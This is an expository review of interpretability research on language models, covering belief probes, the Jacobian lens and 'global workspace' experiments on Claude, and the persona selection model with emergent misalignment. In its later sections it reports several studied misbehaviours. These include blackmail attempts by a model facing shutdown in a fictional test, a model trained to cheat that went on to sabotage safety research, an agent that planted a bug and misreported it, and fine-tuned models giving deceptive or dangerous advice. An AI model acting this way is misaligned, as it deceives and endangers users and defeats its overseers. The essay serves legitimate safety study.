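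It is harder to distinguish what is true from what the model takes to be true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer that its usual assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded any question that the assistant got wrong, which removed the cases in which truth and belief differ. This makes sense for their purpose, which was to see whether probes can recover knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role.

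Cases where a model consistently gives the same wrong answer would make the best test, because a probe for the model's beliefs should mark that answer as true, while a probe for the facts should mark it as false. A probe's output can differ from the model's answer. The probe in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* often found the right answer in trials that the model got wrong. Researchers could collect a model's stable mistakes on many subjects, check the probe's output for each, and then shift the representation towards the truth. If the model corrected its answer, and also changed the advice and inferences that had depended on the mistake, it would be reasonable to call the representation a belief.

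## Do language models have a shared internal workspace?

If correcting a model's mistake also corrects the advice that depended on it, then many processes in the network must use the same information. The network could keep a separate copy for each use, or it could have a common format in which one part writes a concept once and any other part can read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) is the fullest test so far of whether models have a common format. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

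The term "shared internal workspace" refers to global workspace theory, a theory of the human mind that the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. At any moment a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can then talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version based on neurons with long-range connections. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of this workspace in the brain, limited capacity and ignition. Ignition is a sudden, all-or-none jump from local activity to sustained activity across much of the brain.

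### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues began with one property of the human workspace, that people can report its contents. They looked for directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later.

An older tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

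Here h is the residual stream vector, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before unembedding. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. This is roughly true of the last layers, but in earlier layers the list often contains meaningless fragments.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the vector at layer ℓ and position t. The final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones will change too. For a small enough change, the effect is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number at the end moves when each number at layer ℓ moves. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts, then apply it before unembedding:

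J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity. A concept can affect the output in ways specific to one prompt. Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel these effects, leaving the concept's general tendency to make the model say a certain word.

One prompt asked for the colour of Mars without naming the planet. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens, which uses regression to predict the model's final output from each layer, showed "red" from early on. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic invited, explains that a regression learns what usually follows from a given state, including conclusions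 the model has not yet reached. The Jacobian used in the J-lens measures the effect of a change too small to set off the processing that leads to those conclusions.

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues partly fixed this with a "template lens", which derives a vector for a longer word from the activations that typically come just before it. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in free text, avoid this limit but may invent details. The J-lens also lists concepts without showing how they combine, so it does not solve Chalmers's problem of distinguishing an instruction to kill from an instruction not to kill.

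### Why the J-space is not a subspace

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so these vectors can typically be combined to make any activation. Describing an activation as "a combination of lens vectors" would therefore not distinguish it from other activations.

Gurnee and colleagues found, however, that only a few lens vectors are strongly active at once. They define the J-space as the set of all points of the form

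a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

where the v's are any k lens vectors and k is usually 25 or less. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, which an algorithm finds approximately.

The J-space is not a subspace, because adding two of its members can give a point outside it. For example, suppose the lens vectors for "cat", "dog" and "red" lie in a flat plane, 120 degrees apart. If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays. Adding a point on the "cat" ray to one on the "dog" ray gives a point between the rays, which is outside the J-space, even though linear combinations of those two vectors cover the whole plane. With a larger k, the rays become cones, one for each possible choice of k tokens. How much of an activation lies in the J-space therefore depends on the researcher's choice of k.

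### Report, and the 6–7% figure

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these vectors control what a model reports by telling the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component of equal size, the model answered "Rugby". This is unsurprising because the lens selects vectors for their effect on output.

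In a second, less direct test, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. When they added the "lightning" vector to the activations on the user's message, the model named lightning only when its reply reached the description of the thought. It named the implanted concept in most trials.

Lens vectors can therefore drive reports, but other representations of the same concept might work just as well. To check, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component, with k set to 16, and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

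Variance here means squared length, so if a concept vector has length 1, a 6.5% share gives a J-space component of length √0.065, or about 0.25, and a remainder of length 0.97. The figure does not mean that 6–7% of the model's concepts or neurons belong to the workspace. It would also change with k, and part of it is probably chance, since the best 16 directions from a vocabulary-sized list will match any vector a little. For whole activations, though not for concept vectors, the researchers subtracted the share that random directions would explain, and the remaining share never exceeded 10%.

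The small component had most of the effect. Swapping concepts along it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure lens vectors. The researchers had rescaled both parts to the same length, whereas the remainder is nearly four times as long in the original vectors. This difference does not seem to explain the weak effect, because the remainder produced few reports in the implanted-thought test even when they made it several times stronger. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values during the swap test, the remainder's success rate fell from 5% to zero, so the little influence it had must have passed through the J-space in later layers.

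### Holding something in mind

People can keep a thought in mind while doing something else. To see whether the model could do the same, Gurnee and colleagues had it copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later layer, though neither number appeared in the text.

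The target concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it. Telling the model to ignore the concept made it appear less often than telling the model to focus on it, but more often than not mentioning it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. However, merely mentioning the concept, without any instruction, made it appear almost as often as telling the model to focus on it, so much of the effect may be priming rather than deliberate control. The better evidence for control is that the concept appeared much less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the prompt merely mentioned it.

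Another experiment tested whether instructions affect the J-space in particular. The researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was Python, then had it read the code. "Python" became much stronger in the lens. A probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely responded, though it responded strongly to real Python. The same happened with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The model seems to have added a label to the J-space without changing how it represented the text itself.

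### Reasoning without words

The third property is the use of unspoken intermediate steps. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

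These experiments resemble the one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, but the directions come from a general method rather than from features found for one prompt. Swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8". This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the "spider" vector contains a little of the "8" vector and the swap changes the answer directly, since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

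The researchers then repeated the two-part split with probes for the intermediate concept, again made without the lens. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when they held the J-space coordinates fixed.

When the larger Opus 4.5 worked through a calculation with more steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Patching activations at those layers confirmed that the model used these values in that order.

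### One vector, many uses

If lens vectors work as a common format, any process that takes a country as input should be able to use a country's vector. This property is the one that most resembles broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues made the same replacement of "France" with "China" on several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The overall results were mixed. In 192 trials covering 16 such questions, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.

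Success rates varied widely around the average. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words worked in none at normal strength. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. Perhaps the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its internal representation of a number doesn't align with the vector for the number's name. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it is much stronger evidence of a shared format for countries than for concepts in general.

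### What the model can do without it

Global workspace theory also predicts that routine work continues without the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave the model passages without naming their language, then swapped that language for another in the J-space while the model processed the question.

| Task, for a Spanish passage | Normal response | With "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
|---|---|---|
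| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence is a change of language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all the tasks, but only some tasks depended on it. In a second example, the model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width, which requires counting characters. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

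The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still write fluently, judge sentiment and grammar, find answers in a passage, and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets were well below the level of those from an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

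It is less clear that "flexible" tasks need the J-space and "automatic" ones do not, as Gurnee and colleagues describe it. They list recalling a single fact among the tasks that do not need the J-space, yet removing it badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, a quiz in which the model has to produce the answer itself. They say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space and suggest defining "automatic" tasks as those that do not, but then the prediction that automatic tasks do not need it could never fail. The language and line-width experiments are stronger evidence because they use the same information for both kinds of task, and the researchers could say beforehand which task was which.

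### Training a model by what it would say if asked

If silent reasoning uses the same vectors as speech, then changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Take 10,000 tasks, let Haiku 4.5 work on each, and cut the transcript off at a random turn.
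2. Add a question that invites reflection, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a reflection on the task, with principles from Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) in front of it.
4. Remove the principles, and train the model to produce the reflection. The rest of the transcript doesn't count towards the loss.

Neither test included a prompt to reflect. In one, the model was given a transcript in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, had planted one, and now had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other, the model had a hidden instruction to deceive users while playing a professional role, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

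Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the lens. Removing the vectors for 176 such words brought the trained model's score on the first test back up to 0.22 and left the original model at 0.25. In the second test, the trained model's score rose to 0.23, but the original model's also rose, to 0.48, so some of the damage was unrelated to the training. The first result fits the workspace account well. Nanda liked the technique but considered it weak evidence for the account, since researchers with several other theories of how models work could have come up with the same experiment.

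Nanda objects more specifically to an experiment on blackmail, which gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario where an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. "Leverage" and "threat" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything, along with "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the vectors for words that mark the scenario as a test, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that the intervention may just have stopped the model from writing words like "test". What it writes early in a response affects what it does later, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an unspoken suspicion. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them.

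### Other models and better lenses

Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft, and he and two students tried the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts. He says that they replicated the core claims, but the details are less tidy:

- Swaps changed the model's verbal reports, though only weakly.
- Telling the model to hold something in mind had a moderate effect.
- The lens found the correct spelling behind a typing error and the English word behind a foreign one.
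- The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model.
- On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

The last result matters most because it is what we would expect if "France" merely contained some of "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two steps. He finds Anthropic's own evidence on this point convincing. But until someone repeats the test with harder questions on another model, the best evidence for silent reasoning through lens vectors comes only from Claude.

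Results on a much smaller model were worse. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after refitting on 150 sequences. On its own, this is weak evidence against the J-lens, because Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse at anticipating the model's output and don't regard that as its purpose. But in the replication, the J-lens also did worse on a task chosen because the theory predicts it should do better there. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have a workspace.

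Two later versions of the lens improve on the original. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) introduces the first. The J-lens calculates its Jacobian backwards from the last layer, so errors build up by the time it reaches the early layers. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating certain quantities, such as the scaling factor in each normalisation step, as constants during the backward calculation, without changing how the model itself runs. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. In nearly every model tested, removing R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions. The R-lens did not improve readouts in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

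The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, includes this change. It also sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other lenses.

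The R-lens undermines part of the original account. Gurnee and colleagues found almost nothing meaningful in the first third of Sonnet's layers, and placed the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. They acknowledged that the early layers might look empty only because their lens could not read them, and this seems to be true in the open models, at least.

### Is it a workspace?

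Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in a common format, but doesn't feel qualified to judge whether this resembles a global workspace. He calls this shared store a "cognitive space" or working memory, and had expected something like it. A model looks up "basketball" on reading "Michael Jordan" before it is clear what the fact will be needed for, so it makes sense to store the fact in a form that many later processes can use. The analogy with the brain needs further evidence about capacity, ignition and how information spreads.

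Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but their first draft raised several doubts. One was that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four. Gurnee and colleagues then had the model read lists of unrelated words. Only about six of the words already read were present in the J-space at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including animals the list had not reached yet. Most of the 25 concepts therefore seem to be aspects of a few ideas.

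Dehaene and Naccache also saw no proof of ignition. In response, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is some evidence of a real change at that depth, regardless of what the R-lens can read in earlier layers. But activations outside the J-space switched too, only slightly later and less sharply. The experiment shows that the network settles on one reading of an ambiguous word, but not that ideas compete to enter a workspace.

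A harder objection is that transformers lack recurrence. In the brain, loops between regions keep a thought active, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache themselves offer two partial replies. Successive layers can stand in for successive moments in time, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. Gurnee and colleagues add that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers. Beyond that, it has to output tokens and use them as input. The model still has no spontaneous activity like that of a resting brain. The lack of recurrence weakens the comparison with the brain but doesn't affect whether many parts of the network read the same vectors.

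Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that the researchers selected vectors for reportability and that the other properties naturally go along with it. Later layers use any information that a model can report, so the network will appear to broadcast it. He notes that even the logit lens, a still more direct measure of reportability, captures much of the same structure. He also criticises Gurnee and colleagues for excluding the final layers, which they call "motor" layers because these encode the word the model is about to output. They admit that they drew this boundary partly after the fact and without a principled definition.

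He is at least partly right about broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues report that the next MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But they chose those vectors for their effects on the rest of the network, so some amplification was to be expected. Stronger evidence comes from the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best copy lens vectors from one position to another. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which the model reported implanted thoughts from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

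The objection fails for silent reasoning. In Claude, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer. A network that did all its reasoning in a different format and translated the result into words only at the end would not show this change, though its lens vectors would still control what it said. The selectivity results could also have come out differently, since nothing in the definition of the lens guarantees that a model will keep writing Spanish after the swap.

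Hoel also questions the division into early, middle and late layers. In Sonnet 4.5, lens vectors are arranged similarly within each of these three blocks of layers and differently between them. He cites an independent analysis of open models that found no such clear blocks. Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen, and the R-lens showed two or three in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers made it look sharper than it is. The three-part structure is therefore not a reliable sign of a workspace, though the experiments on reasoning don't depend on it.

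The label matters to Dehaene and Naccache because, on their theory, being conscious of something just means having it in the global workspace. They think Claude approximates the architecture of conscious processing, but urge caution because it has no body, no lasting memory of events and a different sense of self. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hoel thinks this kind of evidence could not settle the question. If a theory equates consciousness with information available for report, and researchers then use reports to detect consciousness, no experiment can prove the theory wrong.

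## Is an AI assistant best explained as a character the model plays?

According to one influential theory, an AI assistant is a character that the network writes as, and a good way to predict what the assistant will do is to ask what that character would do. The same network can also write as Sherlock Holmes or an angry forum user. When Claude writes "I" in reporting a thought that researchers have planted in its activations, the word could therefore refer to the network or to the helpful assistant it is writing as.

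### From simulators to the persona selection model

Two works from 2022 set out the idea. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas argued that a network trained to predict text can learn to represent the writer's beliefs and goals, because these help to predict what comes next. In the essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the network from the characters it produces, as one might distinguish the laws of physics from the things they govern. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots and suggested that we can say a chatbot "knows" or "wants" something if we are describing the part it is playing.

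*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gave the idea its current name and collected the evidence for it. The paper starts from the base model, which has to predict stories and arguments as well as facts. For example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what each person knows and wants. The paper calls such characters personas. On this view, a chatbot is a network that continues a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant.

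In its formal version, the persona selection model makes four claims:

1. Pre-training teaches the network a probability distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant.
2. Post-training changes this distribution by supplying evidence. If the Assistant gives response y to request x in a training example, personas that would respond that way become more probable and the others less so.
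3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the AI system behaves.

The second claim resembles Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Suppose there are only three possible Assistants, and the training data shows the Assistant putting a security flaw into a program when the user just wanted working code. With invented numbers, the probability of each Assistant might change as follows.

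| Kind of assistant | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

If the user had asked for flawed code, all three might have written it equally often, and the probabilities would have stayed the same. The calculation is only an analogy, because networks learn by gradient descent. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support treating all post-training as an update of this kind.

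They also say that the theory does not require the Assistant to be a single consistent persona, or its traits to explain everything the system does. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for operating a tool, and the network may play the part badly or stop playing it. In one known case, chatbots asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually produced text resembling their pre-training data.

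The network and the Assistant are therefore different kinds of thing. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs or goals to the network, but think it makes sense to attribute them to a character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, points out that we can discuss Hamlet's psychology even though Hamlet isn't real.

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a model to play a character. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) distinguishes three views. Realists say that a network playing a persona really has the persona's mental states, simulationists say that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists say that it generates a fictional character. The paper defends fictionalism, arguing in part that realists cannot explain how training would produce the mental states. According to the paper, fictionalism explains the same data as the other two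 views, so the experiments below don't depend on which view is right.

### How narrow training changes the whole character

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one narrow task and look for changes in its other behavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

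"Emergent Misalignment" also describes a model trained on a version of the data in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. This model showed no broad misalignment on the paper's standard questions. The assistant's responses were similar in both datasets, so if training on insecure code caused broad misalignment simply by damaging the model, both should have produced it. According to the persona theory, insecure code is evidence of malice when the user didn't ask for it, but of following instructions when the user did.

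Anthropic found something similar when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. Harmless behaviour can spread too. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states.

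Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that other kinds of bad training data cause broad misalignment, as insecure code does. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and all eight had this effect. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

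They got the same effect with reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, where the only signal was a score that favoured wrong answers. Because this training used no examples, the result makes it less likely that malice in the wording of training examples caused the effect. In some of these models, the written reasoning described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

Much of the other behavioural evidence is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and another Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues take such remarks as signs that the network draws on human personas. But a network trained on human writing might produce these phrases under almost any theory.

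### The "toxic persona" and the Assistant Axis

If fine-tuning selects a different character, the network should contain a trace of that character. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

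One of the ten, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had a particularly strong effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. In pre-training documents, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that fine-tuning used something the network had already learned about such characters.

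Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The features also included ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. "Persona" may overstate what some of these represent, since sarcasm is a tone or trait rather than a whole character.

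Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a simpler method, which finds a direction for a trait without a sparse autoencoder. Researchers collect responses in which the model shows the trait and responses in which it doesn't, and average the activations at one layer over each set. The persona vector is the difference:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Suppose an activation had only three numbers. If evil responses averaged (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and ordinary ones averaged (0.5, 1.0, 0.3), the vector for "evil" would be the difference, (1.5, 0, 0.2). The middle number is the same in both averages, perhaps because it encodes the topic of the questions, so it cancels. Researchers can then measure how far a new response lies along this vector, or use the vector to steer the model.

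Chen and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both prompts and training data could move the model along these vectors, which supports the idea that fine-tuning works partly like telling a model which character to play. But a difference of means includes everything that differs between the two sets being compared, such as vocabulary and tone, so the vector may contain more than the trait it is named after.

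Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the approach to whole characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt. This gave 1,200 responses per role.
2. Another model discarded the responses that didn't fit the role.
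3. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get a vector for each role, and looked for the main directions in which these vectors differed.
4. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the model's default responses minus the average for the responses in which it fully played a role.

In all three models, the direction of greatest variation ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. This direction was closely aligned with the Assistant Axis. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the other nine directions checked, the Assistant was much nearer the middle, at least 0.27 from either end.

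Steering along the axis changed the identity the model gave in its replies. When Qwen was prompted to act as an economist, its replies normally still named Alibaba as its developer. When it was steered away from the Assistant, its reply gave São Paulo as its place of origin. Steering the models further often made their replies mystical or theatrical.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent harmful behaviour. At several layers, they changed the activation h whenever its position along the axis fell below a threshold τ:

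h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. If the threshold is 5, the formula adds 2v to h when its position is 3 and leaves h unchanged when its position is above 5. In Qwen and Llama, this method cut by nearly 60% the harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

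The models could also leave the Assistant's usual range without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With the threshold in place, it gave a more cautious answer.

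The axis does not measure how good a character is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, the model's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its later willingness to answer harmful questions. Predicting harm therefore also requires knowing which character has replaced the Assistant.

### Do the characters come from pre-training?

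According to the theory, post-training mostly selects from characters the network has already learned. Lu and colleagues tested this by steering base models with the axis taken from the corresponding chat models. The steered base models became more likely to continue an opening such as "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. This suggests that the Assistant builds on existing ideas of helpful professionals.

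They also found nearly the same main directions in Gemma's base model as in its chat version. This is weaker evidence because both models processed the same responses, which the chat version had written. The two models may simply have represented the differences between those texts in the same way.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests the theory more directly. Vectors taken from early in pre-training still steered the finished chat model, so at least some of these directions survive all the later training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base and chat models, and cites this as support for the theory. But a probe can't show that the Assistant's behaviour depends on this information.

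*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose developers put a good character into the pre-training data from the start. At the end of pre-training, one of these models scored 52.1% on a test of the desired values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.23). Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. That fits the theory well, since nothing makes a base model especially likely to answer as the character its developers prefer.

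Marks and colleagues caution that the evidence from inside the network may be skewed. Features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones that arise later, so researchers might mostly find the features that support the theory. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen. They trained their sparse autoencoder on pre-training data because they hypothesized that the important representations form at that stage. This was reasonable, but it made the method better at finding features from pre-training than ones that arose later.

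Another study estimated that under 1% of features were specific to post-trained models. These features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Their small share offers little reassurance, because even a few new features could greatly affect behaviour if they determined when the model refuses or what it tries to achieve.

### What would count against the theory?

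Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona in the training data would be evidence against their theory. They discuss three apparent examples and explain each as the model making mistakes in playing the character.

The first is odd mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Either way, the author's attempt to write the character explains the line, unless the line served some other purpose, such as a coded message.

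This is a fair defence, and researchers can check it by seeing whether the network makes the same error when writing as a mathematics professor or completing a textbook. If it does, it probably lacks the ability to do better. If it gets the answer right, lack of ability doesn't explain the Assistant's error.

Self-contradiction is harder to explain this way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 began its answer with "No", although it had already confirmed the sum in its reasoning, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the network represented the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who says "No" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

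A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve character, is that training left the model with a habit of starting such answers with "No". An intervention could help distinguish the two explanations. If the network treats the sum as a trick question, suppressing its representation of trick questions should remove the error. If the error is a habit, it should depend on the wording and persist after the suppression.

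The third example is near-gibberish strings that researchers have optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that a network treats such a string as evidence about the Assistant's character. They suggest that the string exploits a bug in the network, like getting a story's author drunk. It makes the response begin with something like "Sure", and the network then continues as a character who has agreed to help. On this account, the theory explains why the network keeps complying after that opening, but not why the string produces the opening.

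A high-level explanation can reasonably have exceptions of this kind. A cash register that gets some sums wrong because of a broken gear is still an adding machine, and an engineer can find the broken gear. But if human-like behaviour is taken to show that the network is playing a character, and any other behaviour is taken to show that it is playing one badly, no observation can refute the theory. To avoid this, researchers need independent evidence of the fault or a prediction of when it will occur.

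Emergent misalignment raises a similar problem. Most insecure code probably comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. If the careless and malicious assistants in the table above had been equally likely to add a flaw, carelessness would have remained nine times as probable as malice however many examples the model saw, and the theory would have predicted a sloppy assistant. In the real data, every example contained a flaw and gave no warning of it. That makes malice more plausible, but it is easy to say so after seeing the result.

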